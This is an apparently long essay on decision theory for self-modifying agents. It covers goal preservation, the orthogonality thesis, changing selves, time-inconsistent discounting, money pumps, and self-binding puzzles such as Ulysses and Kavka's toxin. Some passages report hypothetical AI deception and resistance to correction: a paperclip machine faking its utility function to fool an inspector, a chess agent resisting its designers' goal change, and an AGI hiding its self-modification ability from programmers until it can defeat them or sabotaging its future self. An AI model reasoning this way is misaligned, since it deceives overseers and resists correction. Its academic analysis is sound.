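Parfit points out that it may be even better to appear trustworthy without being so. Suppose the machine could keep its old goal and display a false one, and that the supplier would detect this with probability q. Faking is then worth an expected 10q + 110(1 − q) = 110 − 100q paperclips. An honest change is worth 80 if the supplier always believes it, so the machine has reason to make one only if q is above 0.3.

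Miller and colleagues use cases like this against a version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. A referee of their paper distinguished a strong form of the thesis, in which most goals are compatible with most environments at every level of intelligence, from a weak form, in which most goals have some environment that suits them. The paper disputes the strong form, arguing that an agent clever enough to see what it could gain from a different goal would adopt one, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. In very competitive environments, agents might even converge on nearly the same utility function, one designed to influence other agents.

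The wire example supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. A machine that wanted staples would have the same reason to add a penalty for broken promises, but it would still make staples. Each agent has reason to give up only as much of its goal as the bargain requires, so the agents would end up nearly identical only if competition forced them to give up almost everything that distinguished their goals. Miller and colleagues add that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of artificial general intelligence.

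### Fair and unfair problems

If an agent would do better as a different agent, whether that counts against it depends on why it does badly. Suppose a millionaire fines everyone who calculates expected utility and rewards everyone who picks the first option in alphabetical order. People who calculate will lose money, but this is no evidence against calculating, since another millionaire could just as easily fine the alphabetical choosers. A decision problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it reaches its decision, so the millionaire's problem is unfair.

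Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor fills the box for anyone who would take only that box, whatever their reasons. Causal theorists nonetheless make a similar complaint about it when they say that it rewards irrationality.

The supplier's offer is fair too, because the supplier ships to any machine that would make the nails and reads the utility function only to find out whether the machine would. The robber gives up because the owner won't open the safe. A sober owner who was certain to keep it shut would have been just as well protected against the threat, provided the robber could tell. In both cases the agent needs a different policy. Changing its motives is one way to get it, but an agent whose decision rule made it keep its promises could get it without changing its goal.

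Real inspection would be less complete. A supplier might be able to read a machine's utility function but not follow the reasoning by which a paperclip maximizer would keep its word. It would then turn away machines that would have made the nails, and the payoff would depend on how they decide. The drug has an advantage over a silent vow for the same reason, because the robber can see it working. Much of the bargaining between agents that can inspect each other would probably be unfair in this way. An agent may still have good reason to change, since it has to deal with inspectors as they are, but its failures with them are weaker evidence against its old decision rule.

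Parfit would not treat even a fair problem as a refutation. Suppose that people could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when this is worse for them. According to the theory that everyone should pursue their own interest, they should acquire this belief, perhaps by paying hypnotists who would also make them forget how they got it. Parfit rejects the view that this would justify the belief. He argues that if the self-interest theory is true, the belief is false, because the two contradict each other, and if the theory is false, its recommendation gives the belief no support.

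A causal decision theorist who would pay to become a one-boxer can use the same defence. It protects the claim that the theory is true, but it is less useful to someone who has to build an agent and wants it to do well, because an agent built on that theory might replace its decision rule at the first opportunity.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

The paperclip machine changes its goal because it gains by doing so. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that a rational agent may drop a goal even when doing so doesn't help achieve that goal. They dispute the claim by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because this makes them better at achieving them. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing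 one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want a conclusion that holds for almost any goal, good or bad.

Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and that night she decides to give up the goal. When a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she declines. According to Southan and colleagues, Ronya is never means-irrational, because she never fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has at the time. They do not predict that agents will behave like this, and they accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

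The obvious reply is that Ronya goes wrong on Monday, when she makes the decision. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. A critic in the forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes it using a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint the wall and never finish it. She knows this but doesn't press the button. The critic says that she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and isn't doing something necessary to get one.

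Southan and colleagues agree that it would normally be irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. By the time the wall has gone unpainted, painting it is no longer Marian's goal, so she has not failed at any goal she has. The critic answers that people are means-irrational when they fail to take the necessary means to a goal, not when they fail to achieve it. A painter is not irrational if a flood washes away her work, but she is if she never buys paint, even if a neighbor happens to do the job for her.

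The critic has the stronger argument. Suppose Marian threw away her only brush on the first day, knowing she could not get another. Southan and colleagues would call that irrational. Yet the wall ends up the same whether she discards the brush or the goal, and she can foresee this in both cases. The difference is that if she discards the brush, she will have an unfulfilled wish on the second day. Her aim was to have a blue wall, not to avoid unfulfilled wishes, so this difference does not matter.

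Several people in the discussion suspected that the argument relied on an odd way of evaluating the future. One contrasted Σ V₀(sₜ), which scores the state of the world at every time t by what the agent values now, with the hedonistic formula Σ Vₜ(sₜ), which scores each state by what the agent values at that time. Southan denied that the paper was about hedonistic agents, because it claims only that giving up a goal "does not dissatisfy anything", not that doing so satisfies anything.

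That suggests a third way of counting lapses, in which a lapse counts only if the agent has the goal at the time. Ronya then has no lapses whether she keeps her goal or drops it. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she will be too ill to eat the cake. The expected number of lapses is then 0.1 if she keeps the goal now and still zero if she drops it. An agent that tried to minimise lapses of this kind would give up every goal it might fail to achieve. Southan and colleagues don't say that an agent should do this, but if minimising such lapses is not worth doing, it is hard to see why having none should make Monday's decision rational.

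Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and people often drop intentions. In work on AI, a goal is often a utility function that the agent uses to compare its options, which is the sense that *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses. Another commenter thought that a goal with no desire behind it was hardly a goal, and Southan agreed that this was the objection to pursue. Southan also conceded that "timing problem" was no longer the best name for the argument, which had changed during revision.

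The narrower claim that means-rationality does not settle how an agent should evaluate its future still holds. Everitt and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their hedonistic agent maximises its own formula perfectly and still rewrites its goal. One commenter argued that AI systems will probably judge the future by their present values anyway, because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it needs more assumptions than Omohundro's argument, which should apply even to agents unlike any we know.

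*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument that almost any agent will try to preserve itself. Surviving may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. The same applies to keeping a goal. An agent that wants both paperclips and staples but can't make both well might do better by its current goals if it stopped wanting one of them.

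### Whose values should count

People often face choices that will change what they care about, such as whether to emigrate or have a child. A realistic agent would judge these choices entirely by its present utilities. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that this is hard when a choice leads to what she calls a transformative experience. Such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and changes their core preferences or goals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). In an example from Paul (2019), Dracula invites you to become a vampire. However much you learn about vampires beforehand, you can't know what it is like to be one, so you don't know what utility to give being one.

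The change in preferences would be a problem even for someone who knew exactly what to expect. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational choice should then depend only on the person's earlier preferences. Relying only on the later preferences is no safer. In a paper on nudges (small interventions that steer people's choices), Pettigrew discusses testing whether a nudge was legitimate by asking people afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

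Pettigrew (2014), in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, uses three cases to argue that the answer depends on the kind of value involved:

- You love Disney's water parks, and a new one has a 20-year waiting list that costs £100 to join. You know that you won't enjoy water parks by then. Pettigrew says that you should not join, so only your future utilities count.
- You hold liberal views on immigration but expect to become illiberal over the next 20 years. You can choose now the policy that your country will have then. Pettigrew says that you should choose a liberal one, because you regard your future view as wrong.
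- You have a new friend, and you can also accept a dream job abroad that starts in 20 years. At present you prefer 20 years of friendship followed by the job. By then you will prefer to stay with your friend. Pettigrew thinks that both preferences matter, and that it matters how long you will have each.

He therefore divides utility into three parts:

U = OU(now) + Σ ESU(t) + Σ MSU(t)

OU is the value you think an outcome has objectively, such as the value of a just policy, and only your present judgment counts. MSU is the value of an experience while you are having it, such as a water park ride. ESU is the value you place on having a certain kind of life, including the parts that have not happened yet. Your present and future selves all contribute to the sum.

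Someone who judges only by present utilities can explain the water park case without this machinery. You may want your future self to have a good time, whatever it enjoys by then, and a water park would not provide that. The friendship case is harder to explain this way, because your present self has a definite view about how your life should go and your later self will disagree with it.

In the comments, Paul tested the proposal with the case of a woman who is happily childless but whose values would reverse if she had a child. Pettigrew gave her 1 unit of momentary and 1 of enduring utility for being childless, and −1 of each for being a parent. If parenthood swapped these numbers, he said, she would get 2 units at each moment of either life, so she should be indifferent. If it instead made her assign 2 units of each kind to being a parent, she would get 4 units at each moment as a parent,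 so she should have the child. Paul objected that to be rational, the woman would have to become someone she has no wish to be, or in Paul's words, "replace your current self with a new kind of self". If she chose by her current values instead, she would be irrational by Pettigrew's rule.

Pettigrew's later theory, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The person should maximise expected utility using a weighted average of what these selves value, and the weights can give the present self more say. Pettigrew rejects the ideas that utilities never really change, that a higher-order utility function can settle the matter, and that there is one true utility function for everyone.

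Leaving past selves aside, let the woman's present self have weight w and her future self weight 1 − w. Staying childless is worth 2 to both selves, so its weighted average is 2. Having the child is worth −2 to her present self and 4 to the parent she would become, so its weighted average is −2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 6w. She should have the child if w is less than one third. If she judged only by her present utilities, w would be 1 and she would stay childless.

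The result depends on comparing the two selves' utilities, but an agent's preferences do not fix the unit in which we measure its utility. If we doubled all the parent's utilities, her preferences would stay the same, but having the child would now average 8 − 10w, and the threshold would rise from one third to three fifths. Using the rule therefore requires a way to compare how strongly different selves care, as well as a way to choose the weights.

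Averaging can also remove the protection that realistic evaluation gives a goal. For the chess player, keeping its goal was worth 6, and the rewrite was worth 1 by the old function and 10 by the new one. With weight w on the old function, the rewrite averages 10 − 9w, so the player would accept it if w were below four ninths. Pettigrew's 2014 proposal could avoid this by treating a won game like a just immigration policy, as something whose value only the present self decides. It would then lead to the same choice as realistic evaluation. This treatment seems natural for an agent that cares about the state of the world and not about its own experiences.

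Designers might want the weaker protection, however, if they need to correct an agent's goal. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* applies Pettigrew's rule for this purpose. Suppose the chess player's designers want to add checkers to its goal. By the old function, this would lower the player's value from 6 to 3, while by the new one the changed player would be worth 6. With equal weights the change averages 4.5, so the player would still resist, although it would lose only 1.5 instead of 3. To make it indifferent, the designers would need a new function that values the changed player at 9. If the value were any higher, the player would have a reason to make the change itself, even if the designers no longer wanted it.

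## Preferences that move with the clock

Some agents' preferences change simply because time passes, without any event such as becoming a parent. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) develops the economic theory of such agents and illustrates it with the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. If someone gives that day extra weight because it is their birthday, the weight will be the same in June as in August. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it will probably grow as the day approaches.

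A time-translated utility function is defined relative to "now", so each later self uses the same function shifted to its own date. Even if an agent with such a function leaves its code unchanged, its later self can have different priorities, because "now" will refer to a different day. Gandhi keeps his goal by refusing the pill, but this agent may have to modify itself to keep acting on its present preferences.

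### Why only geometric discounting avoids the conflict

Let d(t, k) be the weight that the self at time t gives to a reward at time k, where k is no earlier than t. We can then write two conditions:

Time translation: d(t, k) = f(k − t)

Consistency: d(t, k) = c(t) × d(0, k) for every k from t onwards

Under the first condition, a reward's weight depends only on how far in the future it is. Under the second, each later self's weights are a constant multiple of the first self's. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how plans rank, so selves that meet the second condition always agree about what to do.

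Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent's selves at different times agree in every possible environment only if they weigh future dates in the same proportions. Suppose an agent's first self gives Friday 1.5 times the weight of Saturday, while its Friday self gives it twice the weight. Offered 10 units of reward on Friday or 17 on Saturday, the first self prefers to wait (15 against 17), but the Friday self does not (20 against 17).

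Together the two conditions give f(k − t) = c(t) × f(k). Setting t = 1 gives f(k − 1) = c(1) × f(k), or f(k) = γ × f(k − 1), where γ = 1/c(1). Each extra step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor γ. If a reward received now has a weight of 1, then f(1) = γ, f(2) = γ², and f(n) = γⁿ, which is geometric discounting.

Strotz proved this for continuous time and called it the "harmony case". He explained that a person with a constant discount rate gives 1957 the same importance relative to 1958 whether the year is 1956 or 1957, and so in 1957 confirms the plan made the year before. Lattimore and Hutter derived the discrete-time version from a more general theorem that lets the discount function change as the agent ages.

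An agent that gives up time translation can use almost any weights, provided all its selves share them. For example, it could give a reward on day k a weight of 1/k², counting from the day it was built. On day 10 it would value a reward ten days away a quarter as much as the same reward that day, and on day 100 it would value it 83 per cent as much. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) discusses a consistent discount function that makes the agent more far-sighted over time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to other weights fixed to dates, provided they fall quickly enough.

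A participant in the forum discussion *What information can be derived about utility functions from behavior?* used this point against the claim that consistency requires geometric discounting. The proof covers only agents built to keep measuring time from the present. If an agent could remove that feature, it is hard to see why consistency would still require geometric discounting.

### A reversal and a money pump

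Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days choose to take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day for the $110. Economists often explain such reversals by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of n is weighted by f(n) = 1/(1 + κn). A larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted.

Let κ be 1, and suppose an agent can have 55 units of reward on Friday or 100 on Saturday.

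| When the agent judges | Value of 55 on Friday | Value of 100 on Saturday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, five days before | 55/6 = 9.2 | 100/7 = 14.3 | Wait for 100 |
| Thursday | 55/2 = 27.5 | 100/3 = 33.3 | Wait for 100 |
| Friday | 55 | 100/2 = 50 | Take 55 |

The agent learns nothing new during the week. On Sunday, the extra day's wait lowers the weight by a seventh, from 1/6 to 1/7, but on Friday it cuts the weight in half. Under geometric discounting, the extra day would lower the weight by the same proportion on either date, so the agent's preference would never change.

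A trader can profit from this agent. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for the 55 on Friday. On Sunday, the trader offers to exchange it for a ticket for the 100 on Saturday, for a fee of 1 unit. The agent accepts, because the exchange is worth 5.1 by its Sunday weights. On Friday, the trader offers the 55 back in return for the Saturday ticket and another unit. The agent now values the 55 at 5 more than the ticket, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 55 it started with, less 2 units in fees, and the trader can repeat the process next week. A money pump is a series of trades like this, which the agent willingly accepts one by one but which together only cost it money.

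The pump works only if the agent fails to look ahead. An agent that foresaw Friday's exchange would refuse on Sunday to pay a fee for a ticket it would not keep. But it would still get only the 55, which its Sunday self likes less, and it would pay up to 5.1 on Sunday for a Saturday ticket that it could not exchange.

Access to credit also protects the agent. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money geometrically. At 1 per cent a day, the agent could borrow about 99 on Friday against the 100 due on Saturday, so it would not sell its ticket for 55. The trader can therefore exploit only an agent that has no better way to get its reward early.

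Whether the money pump shows that the agent is irrational depends on whether its selves at different times ought to agree. In a blog post arguing that rationality does not require consistency over time, DiGiovanni adopts time-slice rationality, the view that "you" are not a single decision-maker across different times. Strotz had already written that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and saw nothing obviously irrational in someone whose later plans conflict with earlier ones. On this view, the trader is dealing with two parties who want different things, and each party makes a trade that is good by its own standard.

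This may mean that neither self is irrational, but it doesn't give the Sunday self any reason to accept what the Friday self will do. If the agent can rewrite itself, the Sunday self will want to do so whether or not we call the disagreement irrational.

### Freezing the present weights

People who foresee such a disagreement sometimes precommit. Strotz mentions savings clubs that pay poor interest, and says he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. Since precommitment is not always possible, he also describes a second strategy, which is to choose the best plan among those that one's later selves will carry out.

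He thought people would precommit more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Someone who fixes an action in advance can't respond to news. An agent that can edit its utility function avoids this problem by replacing "now" in the function with today's date, which fixes the weights and leaves the actions open.

Miller and Yampolskiy write the new weights as 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay until the reward and m is the time since the change. If the agent makes the change on Sunday, m is 5 on Friday. Friday's reward of 55 is then worth 55/6, or about 9.2, and Saturday's reward of 100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3. These values are the same as they were on Sunday, so the agent waits for Saturday. If it learns on Friday that Saturday's reward has dropped to 60, it can still change its plan and take the 55, because 60/7 is only about 8.6.

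A realistic agent will want to make this change, because it foresees that an unmodified successor will use different weights. The chess player in Everitt and colleagues' model didn't have this problem, because it discounted geometrically, so its later selves would rank plans the same way it did.

The outcome depends on when the agent gains the ability to rewrite itself. If it can't do so until Friday, it will freeze a weight of 1 for Friday and ½ for Saturday. It will then take the 55, and all its later selves will agree with that choice.

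The date of the change also affects how patient the agent becomes. If it freezes its weights on day s, a reward on day k has a weight of 1/(1 + k − s) from then on. On day s itself, delaying a reward by one day halves its value. The same delay reduces the value by 9 per cent nine days later and by 1 per cent after 99 days, because the curve is steepest just after day s. Suppose two copies of one program gain the ability to modify themselves 99 days apart, and each freezes its weights that day. When the second copy does so, it will require double the reward to wait until the next day, while the first will accept 1 per cent more. Each will want to keep its weights, and the function they both started with gives no reason to favour either date.

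Weights fixed to a past date can also lead an agent to pursue time travel. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a forum post, considers an agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. After 70 years, the agent gives the present roughly 0.1 per cent of the weight it gives to its starting date. If it thinks there is even a small chance of travelling back in time, it may value searching for a way to do so above everything else. This behaviour is consistent, since the agent's first self would have wanted the same. The post proposes that designers regularly reduce the weights on past dates and compensate the agent for the change. One commenter objected that the value of searching depends on whether the search would make time travel more likely, not just on how valuable time travel would be.

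### Looking a fixed distance ahead

Another common design has a sliding horizon. The agent gives full weight to the next N steps, including the current one, and ignores everything after that. The horizon moves forward one step at a time, so each self cares about one step that the previous self ignored.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly this can go. An agent can claim a single prize at any step, and the prize grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next prefers at step 1 to wait for the 2/3. At step 2 it sees the 3/4 and decides to wait again. It keeps waiting forever and never gets a prize. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 claims the 3/4 at step 3, because the 4/5 available one step later is worth only 0.72 to it.

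If the two-step agent could design its successor at step 1, it would want one that looked only at step 2. That successor would take the 2/3 at once. In general, an agent that looks N steps ahead wants its next self to look N − 1 steps ahead and the one after that N − 2. It therefore turns itself into an agent that does not care what happens after a fixed date. This would be an unwelcome surprise for designers who gave it a short horizon to simplify its calculations but meant to run it for years.

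Giving the agent a fixed lifetime from the start avoids the conflict. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) do this in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* to keep time-inconsistency from complicating their comparison of decision theories. Their agent adds up its utilities until a final step m and ignores everything later. If m is 100, the agent looks 90 steps ahead at step 10 and only 10 ahead at step 90, but it plans for the same final step both times. The drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter note, is that someone has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

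Sliding horizons are nevertheless common in game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say that they seem to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward endless delay.

They also prove that small inconsistencies do little harm. The disagreement between two successive selves can be measured by adding up the differences between the weights they give to the same dates. The loss by the first self's standard is at most the total of these sums over all successive pairs, plus a similar term comparing the first self with the one acting when the first self's concern runs out. If no step can yield a reward of more than 1, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that ignores everything 100 or more steps away loses less than 0.0005 out of a possible total of about 9. The two-step agent loses everything because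 its successive selves disagree completely about whether a step just beyond the horizon matters.

### Wanting different things on different dates

An agent can have different goals for different dates without conflict between its earlier and later selves. A courier may want the cart empty on Sundays and full on Mondays. The Sunday self and the Monday self agree about both days, so neither would gain by overruling the other. Strotz's example of birthday champagne is similar, because the champagne's extra value depends on the calendar date.

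Some harmless preferences look like reversals. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz imagines that you like a glass of wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you know you will have some in nine days. You may then want wine today but none in ten days. When the tenth day comes, you will still think you should have none, because you had some the day before.

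These preferences are consistent but not stationary. Preferences are stationary if adding the same delay to two options never changes which one the agent prefers. They are time-invariant if the agent ranks delayed rewards the same way whatever today's date is, as a time-translated utility function does. Millner and Heal (2018) show that any two of consistency, stationarity and time invariance imply the third. For example, the derivation of geometric discounting starts with consistency and time invariance and arrives at a stationary discount function. Schwarz finds consistency intuitively appealing but sees no reason why preferences should be stationary, and attributes the apparent link between the two to a notion of invariance that ignores what happens just before and after the date in question.

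Someone who would take the smaller reward today but wait for the larger one if both were a month further off has non-stationary preferences, but won't necessarily change their mind when the month is over. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) reports experiments that measured the three properties separately. At least half of the subjects were consistent over time, but only three quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. A test on a single day would therefore have wrongly flagged some consistent subjects and missed many inconsistent ones. The same would apply to an artificial agent, so a tester would need to offer it the same choice on two dates.

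### Would a rational artificial agent be inconsistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy warn that theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often tacitly assume that a rational AGI would have consistent preferences over time. Economists call an agent rational if it can compare any two options, has no circular preferences and chooses what it most prefers. An agent can meet this definition and still disagree with its later selves. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the standard model of geometric discounting in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

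The paper considers several possible sources of an AGI's utility function. Programmers might choose it, and they could choose a consistent one. It might come from human preferences, which are often inconsistent. Or it might emerge unpredictably from the AGI's code, in which case Miller and Yampolskiy think it would "almost certainly" be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are.

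They are right about the definition of rationality, but "almost certainly" is too strong. There are many more inconsistent discount functions than consistent ones, but this is little evidence of which kind a given process would produce. They also assume that the AGI would measure time from the present. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the year 3000 does not, and its selves will not disagree about when the paperclips should exist. Lattimore and Hutter's bound also implies that a discount function can be inconsistent and still do almost no damage.

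Human preferences are a more convincing source of inconsistency, and they could make an agent inconsistent even if each person was consistent. Suppose an AI serves two people equally, one with a discount factor of 0.9 per day and the other with 0.5. If it averages their weights afresh each day, it gives tomorrow a weight of 0.7. It will take 10 units today over 12 tomorrow, since 12 × 0.7 is 8.4. But if both rewards are ten days further off, the average comes almost entirely from the patient person's weights. The extra day then lowers the weight by only about 10 per cent, so the AI prefers to wait for the 12.

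Earlier work had suggested that group preferences are generally inconsistent unless one person dictates them. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that a group can be consistent if it gives up time invariance. In the example, the AI could give it up by fixing the average on its first day and keeping those weights. But by day 10, the impatient person would supply only 0.3 per cent of the weight on that day's rewards. If the two people wanted different things, the AI would soon be working almost entirely for the patient one.

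Even if an AGI started out inconsistent, it might not stay that way, since it would have reason to freeze its weights as soon as it could. Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons it might not freeze them, at least at first. It might dislike changing itself. It might hide its ability to do so from its programmers until it was strong enough to defeat them. It might not want to lose the few nanoseconds the change would take, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying resources out of reach. The last two reasons would only postpone the change.

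A more lasting obstacle would arise if the AGI's creators had prevented it from altering its utility function. It would then look for other ways to control its future self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might make its future self less intelligent or corrupt the information that self receives. The future self might then do as its past self wished, because it would know that the past self had been a better judge. A safeguard meant to keep the AGI's goals fixed could thus give it a reason to damage its own abilities, which it would not have with a consistent utility function.

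Miller and Yampolskiy add that frozen weights need a clock, and that under relativity, clocks can show different times. If an AGI sent a copy of itself to another solar system at close to the speed of light, less time would pass for the copy, which might return with different preferences about when to receive rewards. A self that disliked its inherited weights might travel near a black hole to change how much time had passed for it. An agent could remove this incentive by tying its weights to one particular clock, although distant copies would need a convention for working out what that clock reads.

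## Cooperating with past and future selves

An agent that can freeze its weights doesn't have to worry about what its later selves will prefer. People can't do this, and neither can an agent whose designers have locked its code, so they have to plan knowing that their later selves will decide whether to follow the plan.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

Homer's Ulysses must sail past an island where the Sirens' singing makes sailors want to stay for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents his problem as a tree with two choice points. He first decides whether to have the crew tie him to the mast. If they do, he has no more choices to make and gets home, somewhat humiliated. If they don't, he hears the song and then chooses between sailing on and staying. These utilities fit the story:

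| Outcome | Before the song | During the song |
|---|---|---|
| Gets home untied | 10 | 4 |
| Gets home tied to the mast | 8 | 2 |
| Stays on the island | 0 | 10 |

A naive chooser starts on whichever plan is best by its present utilities, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. Naive Ulysses picks the plan worth 10, so he sails untied. Then he hears the song and stays on the island, which was worth 0 to him when he set out.

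A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do at each later choice point and plans around that. Sophisticated Ulysses knows that he would stay if he were untied, so he compares 8 with 0 and asks for the rope. He takes his later preference into account just as the courier took the weather into account. The blog post *Aggregating utility across time* concludes more generally that if agents should treat their future selves as they would treat other people, then every series of choices is a single choice, made in a world that happens to contain later choosers.

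A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and sticks to it, even if it later prefers something else. If Ulysses could do this, he would listen to the song untied and still go home. But according to the encyclopedia's entry, resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses doesn't meet, because the song changes his attitudes. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind agents whose attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory.

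### A game between selves

Sophisticated choice treats the agent's selves as players in a game. To solve the game, we start with the last self, which has no successors, and work out what it would do. The previous self takes that choice as given when making its own, and so on back to the present.

Suppose each self gives its own day a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of ½. The agent owns a ripening cheese that will give 6 units of utility if eaten on Monday, 10 on Tuesday or 16 on Wednesday. The Wednesday self would eat it. The Tuesday self would also eat it, since 10 now is better than ½ × 16 = 8. The Monday self therefore knows that the cheese won't last until Wednesday. It compares 6 now with ½ × 10 = 5 and eats the cheese at once.

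A naive agent would compare 6 with 8 on Monday and decide to wait for Wednesday, but then eat the cheese on Tuesday for 10. A resolute agent would wait and get 16. The sophisticated agent gets the least, because it foresees its own impatience and eats the cheese on Monday for 6. Its Monday self has made no mistake, since it values eating on Tuesday at only 5. But the Sunday self gives all three days the same weight and would have preferred even the naive agent's result, so foresight can help the self that uses it at the expense of other selves.

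Jamison and Wegener, in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, propose that the game between present and future selves is more than a modelling device. They cite neuroscientific evidence that people imagine their own future with brain systems similar to those they use to think about other minds. This may show that people predict their later selves much as they predict other people, but it doesn't show how much they should sacrifice for those later selves.

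### The intrapersonal prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent with the same weights can give up 6 units of utility on any day to gain 8 the next day, perhaps by spending the evening cleaning the kitchen. The self that cleans values this at −6 + ½ × 8 = −2.

If the next n selves also pay, each loses 6 on its own day and provides 8 for the day after. Today's self halves both figures, so each later self that pays adds ½ × (8 − 6) = 1 to today's self's total, which becomes −2 + n. Compared with nobody paying, today's self breaks even if two later selves pay and gains if more do. With 30, it is ahead by 28.

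But today's self would do better by 2 if it kept its 6 units, whatever the later selves do. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but they all do worse if they all refuse than if they all cooperate. The dilemma is intrapersonal because the parties are selves of one agent.

A causal decision theorist decides whether to pay by considering what paying would cause. If today's choice has no effect on later ones, paying is worth 2 less than refusing, so no self ever pays. Paying can be worthwhile if it forms a habit. Suppose that paying today would raise the chance that each of the next 30 selves pays from 20 to 30 per cent. That would cause three extra payments on average, which are worth 3 to today's self. After subtracting the 2 it loses by paying, today's self would gain 1.

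Evidential decision theory (EDT) can recommend paying today because doing so is evidence that later selves will pay. Suppose the probability that each of N later selves pays is higher by d if today's self pays than if it doesn't. EDT then recommends paying whenever N × d is more than 2. Over 30 days, a difference of 7 percentage points is enough.

An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can learn about its later selves from its own choice, because they use the same decision rule on nearly the same problem. A long record of past choices weakens this evidence. If the agent has refused to pay every evening for ten years, one payment looks more like an exception than a change of character.

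Introspection may weaken the evidence too. Suppose the agent can tell before acting how strongly it is inclined to pay, and its later selves will share this inclination. Once it knows the inclination, its act may provide no further evidence about them. Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence of EDT, since the agent notices a feeling that would otherwise link its act to something it can't affect. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that suitable kinds of rational deliberation break such links. EDT would then agree with CDT and refuse to pay in the dilemma. But introspection would have to be very good, because with many later selves even a small remaining correlation can justify paying. Over 1,000 days, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

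A resolute agent pays every day because that is the best plan from where it starts. This plan runs into trouble if there is a known last day for paying. The self on that day has no later selves, so paying is worth −2 to it. The self before it has one later self and gets −1. If the plan excuses these two, the two before them become the last and have the same complaint, and so on until no self pays. If each self also counts the 8 units it received because yesterday's self paid, even the last self comes out ahead by 6 and the complaint disappears. But the last self already has those 8 units when it chooses, and it keeps them even if it refuses to pay.

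### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks whether a benefit that has already arrived can give an agent a reason to act. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink it.

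Kavka thinks a million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so you would happily drink the toxin if that were the only way to get the money. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and you can't intend to do something while planning not to do it. The contract also bars outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing a penalty agreement.

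Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like. Intentions depend on reasons to act, as beliefs depend on evidence. The million dollars is offered for intending to drink the toxin, so it gives you a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink.

The machine that needed wire for its paperclips solved a similar problem by changing its utility function to penalize broken promises. The contract in Kavka's toxin puzzle rules out most such devices, but he allows that a promise to yourself could help if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one. You would then have a reason to drink the toxin, because breaking the promise would hurt your pride.

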